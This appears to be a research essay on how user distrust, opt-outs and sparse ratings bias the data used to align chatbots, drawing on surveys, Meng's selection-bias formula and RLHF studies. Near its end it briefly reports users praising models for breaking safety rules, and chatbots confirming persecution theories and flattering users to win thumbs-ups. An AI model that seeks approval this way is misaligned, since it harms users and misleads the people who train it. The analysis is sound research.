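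After opting out of training and switching off the chatbot's memory, one student stopped disguising anything, reasoning that the company would lose a lot of money if it broke its promise. Trust in the opt-out made the student more open, but the company could no longer use those conversations for training. Another student said they would opt out, but left training on after reading the description of the setting.

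People may also leave things out for reasons that have nothing to do with privacy. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) quotes a student who had told ChatGPT about fears that would be hard to share with a close friend. Another student in the study didn't confide in chatbots at all, but said this was because they had never felt the need, not because they were guarding their privacy.

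### What people say they share

Surveys reach more people than these experiments, but many of their questions concern feelings or imagined choices. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) surveyed American ChatGPT users. *Hoovered up as a data point* (Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people in the UK who used a chatbot at least monthly; one of the five researchers worked at Google. *From Awareness to Practice* (Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, 2026) recruited American users through social media and acquaintances.

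The largest sample comes from DuckDuckGo's *Survey*, a June 2026 poll of American adults that included people who don't use AI. DuckDuckGo, a search company, offers a private chat service that competes with ChatGPT, so it has a commercial reason to publicize alarming answers. It also reported the results without weighting them to match the population.

| Survey | People | What they said they had done | What they felt or expected to do |
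|---|---|---|---|
| Tran and colleagues | 300 US ChatGPT users | 47% had discussed health, 35% personal finances and 13% legal matters | 82% considered chatbot conversations sensitive |
| Malki and colleagues | 211 UK chatbot users | 31% had deleted chats, 27% had removed sensitive details from prompts and 7% had opted out of training | 93% were not at all willing to share banking details; 21% said the same of their medical history |
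| Gumusel and colleagues | 267 US chatbot users | Most seldom read privacy policies | 41% were likely to review or change their privacy settings; 70% were hesitant to share medical information |
| DuckDuckGo | 1,944 US adults | 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from people they trusted | 58% were uncomfortable with companies training on their chats |

All the figures in the last column measure attitudes or intentions. The figures in the column before it are closer to behaviour, but they depend on respondents' memory and honesty. Only 6% of the ChatGPT users in the survey by Tran and colleagues admitted to discussing sexual topics, and the researchers suspect that people under-report such uses.

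In Tran and colleagues' sample, 82% of users called their chats sensitive and 47% had discussed health, so at least 29% did both. They describe a stark disconnect between concern and behaviour, but the two can be consistent, because disclosure may be causing the high ratings. Someone who has told ChatGPT about a miscarriage has much more reason to call their chats sensitive than someone who has only asked it for recipes.

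The figures on medical information show how much a question's wording matters. Gumusel and colleagues asked which kinds of information people were hesitant to share with a chatbot, and 70% chose medical information. Malki and colleagues told people to assume the information was relevant to their task, and only 21% completely ruled out sharing their medical history. The first survey also measured hesitation while the second measured refusal, and their samples came from different countries.

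People who say they will change their privacy settings may not follow through either. In the American survey, 41% said they were likely to review or change their settings, but only 7% of the UK users remembered opting out of training. This is the closest figure there is to a public opt-out rate for chatbots. The UK sample had only 211 people, so the true figure for similar users could be anywhere from about 4% to 11%.

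DuckDuckGo's finding about secrets is less dramatic than it sounds because it covers anything a person had kept from a close friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. It would include someone who asked a chatbot how to resign before telling their colleagues. Still, the finding suggests that people can confide in a chatbot without trusting its owner. Only 14% of all respondents mostly or completely trusted large AI companies to protect their data, less than half the share of AI users who had confided in a chatbot.

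Some people find a chatbot less useful because they are careful about what they tell it. Six participants in the UK survey mentioned this problem, including one who worked hard to leave out personal information and got replies that were too generic. If such a person gives a reply a thumbs-down, the company may blame the model for vagueness that came from the question.

### What users get wrong about deletion and opting out

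Malki and colleagues showed the UK users a mock settings page and asked what would happen if they opted out of training. Just over half (54%) answered correctly that the company would stop using their data in future, but that the model would keep what it had already learned from it. Another 36% thought the model would also lose what it had learned from their data. The other 10% believed the company would keep training on their data anyway.

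People were similarly confused about what deleting a chat does. About 53% expected the model to lose what it had learned from their chats at some point after they deleted them, and most of these people thought this would happen immediately. Three-quarters expected the text itself to be permanently deleted right away, but OpenAI can take up to 30 days.

These mistakes could lead people to disclose more or less. A user who believes that deleting a chat also removes what the model learned from it may describe an affair in detail, then delete the chat. Someone who believes that the opt-out is a sham has no reason to use it and may protect themselves by typing less.

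Many people also don't know that companies train on their chats. In DuckDuckGo's poll, 53% didn't know or weren't sure that most chatbots train on conversations by default, and only 25% knew that courts or police can demand chats. Awareness was higher among the UK users, 76% of whom had heard that companies might train on their chats. Part of the difference is that everyone in the UK sample used chatbots regularly. The questions also differed, and a person can know that companies train on chats without knowing that they do so by default.

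Far fewer of the UK users (40%) had heard that a chatbot company's staff might read their conversations, and only 29% knew they could opt out of training.

### Would people share less if they knew more?

The UK survey provides little evidence that people who know about training are noticeably more careful, as they would be if ignorance were the main reason for users' openness. More people had heard of training than of any other practice, but it also worried them least, with 74% slightly concerned or not concerned at all. Malki and colleagues suspect that participants pictured something like ordinary product improvement and didn't realize that a model can memorize parts of its training data and repeat them. People who know about training may therefore still not know about the risk that would worry them.

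About three-quarters of the UK users who knew they could opt out of training had not done so. If every user knew about the setting and opted out at the same rate as these informed users, the overall opt-out rate would rise from 7% to about 25%. That estimate is probably too high, because people who look for such a setting are more likely to want it, so most users would probably remain in the data.

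Tran and colleagues used a different method to test how much being told matters. Each participant judged 30 imaginary cases in which someone obtained their ChatGPT conversations, for purposes such as advertising or training a model. The cases varied in who received the chats, why, and whether the user had known. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the sharing about 4 points less appropriate if nobody had informed them than if someone had asked for their consent beforehand. They rated it about as appropriate when they had only been informed as when they had been asked. Ratings did not clearly differ between chats that went to a hospital, a charity or a large technology company.

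That effect is small, although people already disapproved of most of the cases, rating them 38 on average. The experiment measured approval rather than behaviour, so we can't tell whether uninformed users would type less after finding out.

The student experiment is the strongest evidence that awareness can change behaviour. The panel pointed to a particular Social Security number just as the student was about to send it, a more specific and immediate warning than a privacy policy's explanation of training. The result fits the earlier research on chilling effects, in which a specific danger made people more careful but a general lesson about data collection did not. Even so, the students mostly removed details they considered irrelevant to the task, and they kept names when they thought the chatbot needed them for an accurate answer.

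Better-informed users might therefore protect themselves without becoming much less candid about their problems. A woman who learns how training works could leave her name and town out of a question about her depression, and the company could still learn from the conversation. She could also opt out of training and describe everything, in which case she would still get good advice but the company normally couldn't train on the conversation. Both would be worst off if she left training on and stopped mentioning the depression. None of these studies measured how many people would choose each option.

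### After the reports of September 2026

In September 2026 users had two new reasons to be careful. Reports on Project Lily revealed that OpenAI's contractors were reading ChatGPT conversations, and later that month news outlets reported that AI agents had leaked ChatGPT users' images. Tom's Guide promised in the headline of *OpenAI paid contractors to read ChatGPT conversations* to explain how readers could protect themselves. *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) included advice on keeping chats out of AI training. Many people may have learned about the danger and the opt-out at the same time, as English patients did before the surge of health-record opt-outs in 2021.

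The UK survey suggests that users would be more troubled by the leak than by human reviewers reading their chats. Before either story broke, 63% of participants said they would be quite or very concerned if a cyberattack exposed users' chats, names and email addresses. Only 25% said the same about a company's staff reading chats. But participants were reacting to one-sentence scenarios, and someone who has just learned that a stranger may have read about their divorce could feel quite differently.

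Public figures on how many people deleted chats, opted out or left ChatGPT after these reports are hard to find. The available user totals are from 2025. Tran and colleagues cite more than 400 million weekly users, and Karnam and colleagues cite an OpenAI study that put ChatGPT's users at roughly a tenth of the world's population by July of that year. These totals show how quickly people took up ChatGPT despite their doubts about privacy, but not how they reacted to events a year later.

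Even an up-to-date user total could hide a large reaction to a scandal. If a chatbot with 800 million users gained 40 million in a month and lost 10 million over a scandal, the company would still report 30 million more users than the month before. The total also wouldn't show how many users stayed but opted out of sharing their data or became more guarded.

Earlier incidents provide a little evidence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Ali, Arunasalam and Farrukh of 2.5 million posts in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users there showed more awareness of privacy after security incidents and after OpenAI introduced features that seemed bad for privacy. However, people who post in such a forum follow news about ChatGPT unusually closely, and they may complain about OpenAI on Reddit without telling ChatGPT any less.

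The donated histories cover two later episodes. In May 2025, a court ordered that deleted chats be preserved. That August, researchers discovered that Google search was listing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently made public, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records. Karnam and colleagues analysed chats up to October 2025 and describe a steady rise in the share of participants who disclosed personal data. They do not mention a drop after either event, but they weren't looking for one, and their measure would probably have missed it because someone who went from mentioning personal matters fifty times a month to twice would still count as disclosing.

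## How missing people distort what a model learns

When people avoid a chatbot, opt out of training or leave out what embarrasses them, its developer receives less data. If the missing people would have judged answers the same way as those who remain, the developer loses only precision. If they would have judged differently, the data are skewed toward the judgments of those who remain, which is called selection bias.

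Precision is cheap at the scale of a popular chatbot. Suppose 52% of the public prefers one kind of answer, A, to another, B. (A might tell a user with stomach pain to see a doctor, while B goes through the likely causes first.) A developer that asks n people chosen at random will typically miss the true figure by about

standard error = σ / √n

Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how much people's answers vary, and equals about 0.50. With a million people, the typical error is 0.05 percentage points. If 28% of them drop out at random, the error rises to 0.06 points, which would not noticeably change the model.

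### When wary people leave more often

In the following invented example, the same 28% are missing, but not at random. Everyone who allows training supplies one comparison between A and B.

| | Share of the public | Allow training | Prefer A | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 60% | 90% | 40% | 75% |
| Wary users | 40% | 45% | 70% | 25% |

Across the whole public, 52% prefer A (0.6 × 40% + 0.4 × 70%). In the training data, only 47.5% do (0.75 × 40% + 0.25 × 70%). Under the Bradley-Terry rule, the gap between the two reward scores should be ln(0.52/0.48), or about +0.08. The reward model instead learns a gap of ln(0.475/0.525), or about −0.10, so it scores B higher although most people prefer A.

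With two groups, the error is

error = (share trusting × share wary × difference in participation × difference in preference) / share of people included

which here gives 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.45 × (−0.30) / 0.72 = −0.045, or 4.5 points too low. If the groups took part equally often, or liked A equally, the error would be zero. Distrust alone therefore doesn't bias a model. It has to go along with different tastes in answers.

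The overall opt-out rate is a poor guide to the size of the error. If both groups were half as likely to allow training (45% and 22.5%), the developer would lose half its data, but measured support for A would still be 47.5%. If instead a publicity campaign persuaded every trusting user to take part but no more wary users, the developer would have more data than it started with, but measured support for A would fall to 46.9%.

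The example is built so that a moderate error changes the winner. If 70% of the public had preferred A, an error of 4.5 points would only have made that preference look weaker. The 30-point difference between the groups is a guess, because researchers don't appear to have measured how differently trusting and wary people judge a chatbot's answers. If the difference were only 10 points, with 48% of trusting users and 58% of wary ones preferring A, the public figure would still be 52%, but the data would show 50.5% and the reward model would correctly favour A.

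### Why millions of logs may be worth a hundred people

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng found a general formula for this kind of error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows that the difference between the average in a dataset and the average in the population is always

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

In this formula, f is the share of the population that the data include, σ is again the spread of answers, and ρ is the correlation between being included and giving a particular answer. ρ is negative if people who prefer A are less likely to be in the data. The formula holds however people came to be included, because it only rewrites the error in other terms, but it does require that the recorded answers are true.

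In the invented example, f is 0.72 and ρ is about −0.144, so the error is −0.144 × 0.624 × 0.500, which is again −4.5 points.

Meng also asks how many randomly chosen people would give an equally accurate estimate. For a large population the answer is approximately

effective sample size = f / (1 − f) × 1 / ρ²

In the example, the formula gives about 123 people, so the developer's data estimate the public's preference about as well as a random sample of that size. Because the formula doesn't include the number of logs, this is true whether the developer has conversations from 72% of a million people or 72% of a billion.

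Even a correlation far smaller than 0.14 can distort an estimate. Meng examined a large survey on the 2016 US presidential election and estimated that the correlation between planning to vote for Donald Trump and reporting it was about −0.005. With that correlation, an estimate of Trump's support based on answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of about 400, with an error of roughly 2.5 percentage points.

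Random sampling avoids the problem because it keeps ρ close to zero, and the larger the population, the closer to zero it stays. When people decide for themselves whether to take part, nothing keeps ρ that small. The usual margin of error doesn't reveal this bias, because its formula assumes random sampling. The margin still shrinks as the sample grows, which Meng describes as "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves". With 720,000 people in the example, the developer would calculate that 47.5% was accurate to within about 0.1 points.

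A developer can't calculate ρ from its own logs, because they include only people who took part. It needs an outside benchmark. Meng had the election result, but there is no equivalent record of how the public wants a chatbot to answer a question about stomach pain.

### A quarter of a million answers a week

Vaccination surveys had such a benchmark, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses given. Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared three surveys with that count in their 2021 Nature paper, *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

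| Survey | Number of answers | How it reached people | Error in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | About 250,000 a week | Facebook's news feed | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | About 75,000 every two weeks | Texts and emails | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 at a time | A standing panel, recruited by post from random addresses | 4 points |

According to Harvard (2021), the Facebook survey estimated that 70% of adults had received at least one vaccine dose when the CDC's figure was 53%. The Facebook survey's effective sample size had already fallen below 10 in April. A smaller survey's margin of error included the CDC's figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

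People without a college degree were underrepresented in the Facebook sample by almost 20 percentage points, and they were less likely to be vaccinated. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political affiliation and living in a rural area also mattered, since both affect vaccination and may affect who answers surveys. Trust could have had a similar effect if people who distrusted the authorities avoided both the vaccine and the questionnaire, but the surveys weren't designed to test this.

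The errors grew between January and May, so the big surveys also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising. A chatbot company could make the same mistake if it compares this year's ratings with last year's to see whether its model has improved. The bias can change when opinions change, even if the same kinds of people keep taking part.

Small surveys could be inaccurate too. Bradley and colleagues checked three other small or medium-sized online surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, a survey with about 25,000 answers was off by 37% on average, and one with about 2,700 answers was still off by 14%.

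The direction of the error can change too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* checked 34 German surveys of vaccination among adults under 60. Seven of the eight that began before July 2021 underestimated vaccination, but most of the later ones overestimated it. The typical error overall was 9.8 points. A company that measured its selection bias once and kept subtracting the same amount could make its estimates worse.

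### How training enlarges a small error

An opinion poll that is off by 4.5 points reports a number that is off by 4.5 points. A model trained on the same answers can go much further wrong, because it learns to produce whatever scores higher. If training with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model ran to its mathematical optimum, the result would be

new odds of A = old odds of A × exp(gap in reward / β)

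where β is the strength of the penalty. A low β lets a small difference in reward change behaviour a lot.

Suppose the starting model gives A and B equally often and β is 0.1, a commonly used value. The trained model would give A 69% of the time with the correct gap of +0.08, but only 27% of the time with the biased gap of −0.10. The next table shows how often each group would get the answer it prefers.

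| | Model trained on everyone | Model trained on those who allow it |
|---|---|---|
| Trusting users | 46% | 55% |
| Wary users | 58% | 41% |
| Everyone | 51% | 49% |

Average satisfaction hardly changes, because the public was almost evenly split to begin with, but wary users lose 17 points and trusting users gain 8. A company that tracked only the average might never notice the wary users' loss, especially if it surveyed only users who share their data, because their average would go up.

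Real training stops short of the optimum, so these numbers overstate what a developer would see, but an experiment in *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) shows that amplification does occur. The researchers signed chatbot answers with first names that suggested a gender and a race, then simulated 60 raters who tended to prefer certain names. The raters' average bias was strong enough that an answer with a favoured name would win about 73% of comparisons against otherwise equal answers. The model used the different kinds of name equally often before training on these votes with direct preference optimization, and afterwards put a probability of 0.96 on the favoured kind.

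Ferrara and colleagues introduced this bias deliberately, and real raters' preferences are messier. But the researchers saw the same tendency with real people who liked longer answers. In both cases the raters shared a preference, and training treated it as evidence of quality. Selection can create a shared preference even if no individual rater is biased, by removing the people who would have preferred the opposite.

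### Training on one group at a time

Experiments that remove distrustful people from preference data and retrain a model are hard to find. The closest ones sort people by demographic traits.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, collected ratings from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person judged five chatbot answers, mostly on prompts to do with gender, for qualities such as toxicity and emotional awareness. The researchers then trained separate copies of seven models on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups:

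- Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 points less toxic than those trained on men's.
- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.
- Models trained on White raters' feedback scored almost 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black raters'.

All three differences were statistically significant, but they didn't extend to other qualities. For example, a model trained on women's toxicity ratings was no more or less emotionally aware than one trained on men's.

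These comparisons replace one group completely with another, whereas distrust would usually remove only part of a group. In the invented example, the share of trusting people rises 15 points, from 60% of the public to 75% of the data. If the effect were proportional to this change, a 5-point difference between all-trusting and all-wary models would shrink to about 0.75 points. Amplification might make it larger, but the experiment gives no reason to expect that a moderate number of opt-outs would transform a model's general manner.

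How Ali and colleagues combined ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Keeping every rating, including conflicting ones about the same answer, reduced toxicity by about 24 points, compared with 16 when they kept only the majority's view. A developer can therefore lose minority opinions even when the people who hold them take part. One weakness is that another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the results, although it agreed with human experts 85% of the time.

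*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) tests what happens when a small group chooses between finished models for everyone. PRISM contains conversations and ratings from people in many countries, with details about each person. The researchers repeatedly drew panels of 10 to 100 people, used each panel's ratings to pick the best model, and checked how much the wider population liked the choice. Panels from a single group tended to choose models that suited outsiders less well. Panels of American men, for instance, made worse choices for Americans in general than mixed panels did. Smaller panels also made worse choices more often, because small samples are less precise.

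### Counting the wary more heavily

If a developer knows who is missing, it can give more weight to similar people who remain. The standard method, inverse propensity weighting, divides each person's contribution by their chance of being included:

weight = 1 / probability of being included

In the invented example, each trusting person in the data gets a weight of 1/0.90, or 1.11, and each wary person gets 1/0.45, or 2.22. For every 100 members of the public, the data contain 54 trusting and 18 wary people. After weighting, they count as 60 and 40 people, and support for A returns to exactly 52%.

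The correction reduces precision somewhat because it relies more heavily on fewer people. If only 1% of wary users allowed training, each would count 90 times as much as a trusting user. In a public of a million, 4,000 wary people would represent 400,000, and the whole weighted dataset would be about as precise as one of 25,000 equally weighted people. That is plenty for a common question but could be far too few for something like advice on a rare illness, where the 4,000 might include two patients.

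Recommender systems, which choose films or products for people, have used such weights for years. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the method depends heavily on accurate probabilities, and that setting them remains a major challenge. A chatbot company's task is even harder, because it has to estimate how likely each person was to share when most people didn't.

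Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested weighting directly on preference data. They used 57,750 comparisons from 1,394 PRISM raters and tried to match the US adult population on seven traits, including age, education and religion. In one version, they kept all the raters but gave more weight to those from underrepresented groups. In another, they used sortition, the kind of lottery used to pick citizens' assemblies, to choose a balanced panel of 145 raters, and trained only on the panel's 5,737 comparisons.

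GPT-5.2 then judged the resulting models' answers to 3,000 questions, using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. The model trained with weights beat the one trained on unweighted data 52% of the time (95% confidence interval 50.6–53.4%). The model trained on the panel beat it 62% of the time, with a tenth of the data.

It is hard to tell whether the second result shows that data quality matters more than quantity. Sana and colleagues prove that training with their weights has the same objective, on average, as training on a panel, so representativeness alone can't easily explain why one panel did so much better. They drew only one panel, which may have been a lucky draw. They also gave every model the same number of training steps, so the panel's model went over its data about 20 times and the others only twice. When they shortened the training of the panel's model,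 the ranking stayed the same and the gaps shrank a little. Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the United States.

The 52% is the better estimate of the effect of weighting, which is small. Part of that effect may come from a separate change, since the weighted version also stopped giving more influence to people who had supplied many comparisons.

### When the relevant trait is missing from the records

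Sana and colleagues could reweight because PRISM records who its raters are, which few preference datasets do. A chatbot company may know its users' age or country, but it has no measure of their trust. It could try to use age as a substitute for trust.

Suppose, in the invented example, that half the public is young and half is old, and that 30% of the young and 50% of the old are wary. Older people are somewhat underrepresented in the data. Weighting by age corrects that, but it only raises estimated support for A from 47.5% to 47.6%, while the true figure is 52%. The weighting barely helps because most of the difference in participation is between trusting and wary people of the same age.

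The vaccine surveys had this problem. Household Pulse weighted its answers by education, race, age and sex, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues reweighted one round of the more accurate Axios–Ipsos survey using only age and gender, roughly as the Facebook survey did. This raised its overestimate to 2 points, compared with 11 for the Facebook survey in the same period. Most of the advantage evidently came from how Axios–Ipsos recruited people.

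Even a perfect record of trust might not be enough, because weighting assumes that wary people who allow training resemble wary people who refuse. If 60% of those who allow it prefer A, and 78% of those who refuse do, then 70% of all wary people still prefer A. But the weighted data would put the public's support for A at 48%, when a majority actually prefers it.

A developer also can't use the votes to detect a bias that all raters share. Ferrara and colleagues prove that comparisons reveal how much each rater favours a feature relative to other raters, but not how much they all favour it. If every remaining user prefers direct answers, the votes look the same whether direct answers are better or the people who dislike them have left. The researchers' correction removed 81–95% of the bias they had planted, but only after someone had named the feature to correct. Someone also has to decide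 how often the model should show that feature, and a developer can't do either without knowing what its missing users would have preferred.

### People who stand in for others

When weighting works, it works because people resemble each other. If two patients with the same illness want the same things from a chatbot, the model can learn how to help both from just one of them. Economists call an effect of one person's choice on others an externality. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) study externalities in data sharing, mainly as a threat to privacy, because people who share data reveal something about people who don't.

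In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, each user has a type, meaning the preferences or behaviour that a platform wants to predict. They measure what the platform learns about a user by how much its average squared error falls. Consider two users, Ann and Bea, whose types have a correlation of 0.8. If neither shares data, the platform's error about Bea is 1. If only Bea shares, the error falls by 0.50, because her data are informative but noisy. If only Ann shares, it still falls by 0.32, and if both share, it falls by about 0.60.

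Once Ann has shared her data, Bea's data reduce the error by only 0.28 more, about half of what they would have contributed alone. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in general, each person's data add less the more other people share.

Alignment training loses little when one of a thousand similar users opts out, because the others still provide similar data. The loss becomes serious when a whole kind of person withdraws, because no similar users remain. A company should therefore worry more about a scandal that drives away half the users with a particular illness than about the same number of opt-outs spread across the public.

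People who share their data can reveal only so much about someone who doesn't. If every pair of users has a correlation of 0.5, then in the model, ten people who share would reduce the error about that person by 0.38, a hundred by 0.49, and any number by no more than 0.50. The other half of the error comes from what is particular to that person. This limit matters a good deal for a chatbot that tries to adapt to each user, but less for one trained to suit people in general, which only requires knowing what wary people tend to prefer.

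The model also suggests that both sharing and refusing can spread. If Ann shares, Bea has less left to protect and will accept a lower price for her own data, while if Ann refuses, Bea has more reason to refuse too. At some prices, they could end up either both sharing or both refusing, and neither would want to switch alone. Chatbot users could reason this way only if they knew how much others reveal about them, and most probably don't. But the argument is another reason not to treat a low price for personal data, like the €7 estimate for browsing histories, as proof that people don't value privacy.

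People with different tastes compete to shape what a model learns from preference data, a complication that the privacy model lacks. In the invented example, every trusting person who joins helps other trusting people and pulls the model away from what most wary people want. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) measures such effects in a real preference dataset, both between demographic groups and between individuals in a sample of 100 people. The individual measurements are useful because one person's preferences may poorly represent those of another person of the same age and gender.

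### Questions that nobody typed

Distrust can stop people from asking questions as well as from judging answers. When someone doesn't ask a question, there is no answer to judge. Reweighting can make a topic's only conversation count a hundred times as much, but it can't make up for a topic with no conversations.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a way to correct for topics where few people rate answers. Suppose health makes up 10% of a chatbot's conversations but only 2% of its ratings. The method estimates the quality of health answers separately and gives that estimate a weight of 10%. The simplest version assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users within a topic are equally likely to leave feedback. The full version relaxes this assumption.

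But the 10% comes from the conversations the company has. If fear of exposure keeps people from asking the chatbot half their health questions, the true figure would be above 10%, and the correction would reproduce the shortage. It also wouldn't account for a difference in topic, for example if the missing questions were about addiction and the remaining ones about vitamins.

The answers offered to raters can cause a similar problem. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that standard alignment methods struggle to learn certain cultural values even from PRISM's prompts, because the candidate answers are too alike and raters can't choose an option that none of them contains. The researchers tested this with a language model that judged answers consistently by a stated value, so careless or unrepresentative raters weren't the cause.

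A model can still learn about subjects that people avoid raising with it. Its pre-training data may include a great deal about addiction, and a reward model trained on conversations about grief or debt may apply some of what it learned about tact to conversations about addiction. How well this works depends on how similar the subjects are. Someone hiding a relapse from their family may need a different response from someone grieving openly, and a developer without examples of the first would have trouble checking whether the tact carries over.

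Disguised questions cause another kind of error. A woman who asks about her own drinking as if it were a friend's may give a low rating to good advice on supporting a friend, because it didn't help her. Meng's formula accounts for missing people but not for misleading records like hers, and giving her rating more weight would make the error larger.

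## Who rates answers inside the product, and what their ratings teach

Very few chatbot users ever click a rating button, and distrust may already have kept other people from using chatbots at all. A thumbs-up can mean that an answer was correct or only that it was pleasant to read, so a model trained on these ratings may learn to give either kind of answer.

### How a click becomes a training signal

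A side-by-side choice can go straight into a reward model, but developers have to convert a single thumbs-up first.

One option is to train a model to predict users' reactions. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, did this with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI, which lets people react to a reply with a heart emoji. They labeled a million replies by whether each had received a heart, then trained a model to estimate the chance that a new reply would get one, and used that estimate as a reward. Every reply without a heart counts as a failure in this data, even if it pleased someone who never clicks.

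Another option, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), trains the chatbot directly on liked and disliked answers, without a reward model. The two groups needn't be replies to the same prompts.

Users also judge answers without clicking a rating button. Someone who types "no, shorter" has rejected the previous reply. Researchers call such messages implicit feedback, and a language model can search the logs for them. Behaviour can count too. In *UXBench*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) studied logs from a Chinese AI assistant and treated repeated questions and replies sent too quickly for the user to have read the answer as bad signs.

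### How few people rate

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of records from 372 Google developers who used an internal coding assistant. The developers rated about 200 of roughly 36,000 turns, or 0.6%. At Meta, about 0.1% of messages received a heart. In 40,000 sessions with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues found 65 dislikes but 10,337 repeated questions and 4,773 rephrased ones. Those sessions came from people who had volunteered their logs, so the counts leave out people too wary to share theirs.

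A large company still collects many ratings, since even one rating per thousand messages gives it a million ratings from a billion messages. But under Meng's formula for the error in a self-selected sample, the same degree of selection causes a larger error when the sample is a tiny share of the whole. If people like half of all answers and rate one in a thousand, a correlation of just 0.005 between rating an answer and liking it would put the estimated share of answers they like off by about 8 percentage points.

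Satisfaction does seem to affect who speaks up. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, because satisfied people often just leave. The Google developers' follow-up messages were negative about seven times as often as they were positive. The effect on ratings is

share of ratings that are positive = s × u / (s × u + (1 − s) × d)

where s is the share of answers that satisfy people, u is how often satisfied people click thumbs-up, and d is how often dissatisfied people click thumbs-down. If s is 80%, u is 0.5% and d is 2%, half of all ratings are negative although four answers in five were good. Now suppose a privacy scandal makes dissatisfied users half as likely to click. The positive share rises from 50% to 67%, and the model appears to have improved.

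Developers don't appear to publish who rates their chatbots' answers. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Feedback by Design*, interviewed 16 people about what stops them from giving chatbots useful feedback. Many found it easier to try again or start over, and some couldn't put the problem into words. Four of the five less experienced users hadn't known they could give feedback, so ratings may come disproportionately from experienced users. The researchers didn't identify privacy as a barrier, but they asked about conversations that had gone wrong, not about trust.

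The Google developers hardly rated anything, even though they were using their own employer's tool. Distrust of an outside company can't explain that, so it probably explains only part of why other people rarely rate answers.

### What follow-up messages teach

In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tested whether feedback in ordinary conversations can improve a model. They used WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, which contains chats from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous models. In 109 conversations, they labeled each message after the first as praise, one of four kinds of negative feedback, or no feedback.

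By this count, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards in the WildChat sample contained feedback. Yet WildFeedback, an earlier project cited by Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, found feedback in only 3.89% of about a million ChatGPT conversations. Different definitions of feedback probably explain much of the gap. Liu's team counts a request to label the y-axis of a plot as a sign that the first answer fell short, but the user may have thought of it only afterwards.

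GPT-4o-mini was bad at finding these messages when it labelled the same conversations. Only 61% of the messages it flagged contained feedback, and it missed almost two-thirds of all the messages that did.

For the training experiment, Liu and colleagues collected 20,000 conversations in which the user seemed dissatisfied. GPT-4o-mini then wrote new answers, either from the original question alone or after also seeing the user's complaint. It also answered a random set of questions for comparison. The researchers trained two small models on the results, and separately tried KTO on answers that had drawn praise or complaints. The table gives scores for one of the models, Vicuna-7B, with WildChat data. MT-Bench consists of 80 short two-part questions, while WildBench uses longer and harder requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

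| Training data | MT-Bench | WildBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 |
| Praised and criticized answers, with KTO | 6.15 | 24.3 |
| New answers to random questions | 6.19 | 28.7 |
| New answers to questions that drew a complaint | 6.38 | 28.0 |
| New answers written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 23.4 |

Using the content of users' complaints gave the best result on short questions and the worst on hard ones. As one possible explanation, Liu's team suggests that WildBench requests already spell out what the person wants, and a model trained to guess unstated wishes may follow explicit instructions less closely. Much of the improvement elsewhere in the table comes from copying GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model, rather than from what users said. KTO, which used only whether people seemed pleased, barely changed one score and lowered the other.

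Praise was a particularly poor guide. Requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In the LMSYS data, many of these requests came from people who were trying to get around a model's safety rules and praised it when it complied. A developer that rewarded every praised answer would also reward answers that broke those rules.

### How trust could bias ratings

Wary users may avoid rating answers because a rating can make the conversation available for training. Their absence could skew the ratings, as opt-outs can skew the logs. This is conjecture, since researchers don't seem to have measured whether wary users rate less often than trusting users who have the same opinion of an answer.

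Wary users might also give misleading ratings, as when someone disguises a question and then marks down the answer, but evidence that people give false ratings because they distrust a company is hard to find. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as occasionally adversarial, but the people who praised a model for breaking its rules did so because they wanted something from it.

There is better evidence for the opposite bias, in which very trusting users reward agreement and confident mistakes. In the Anthropic-led study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to classify more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They flagged conversations that might distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgment or take over a personal decision. Users gave the flagged conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.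 In other conversations they studied, Claude had confirmed persecution theories and written messages for people to send to a partner word for word.

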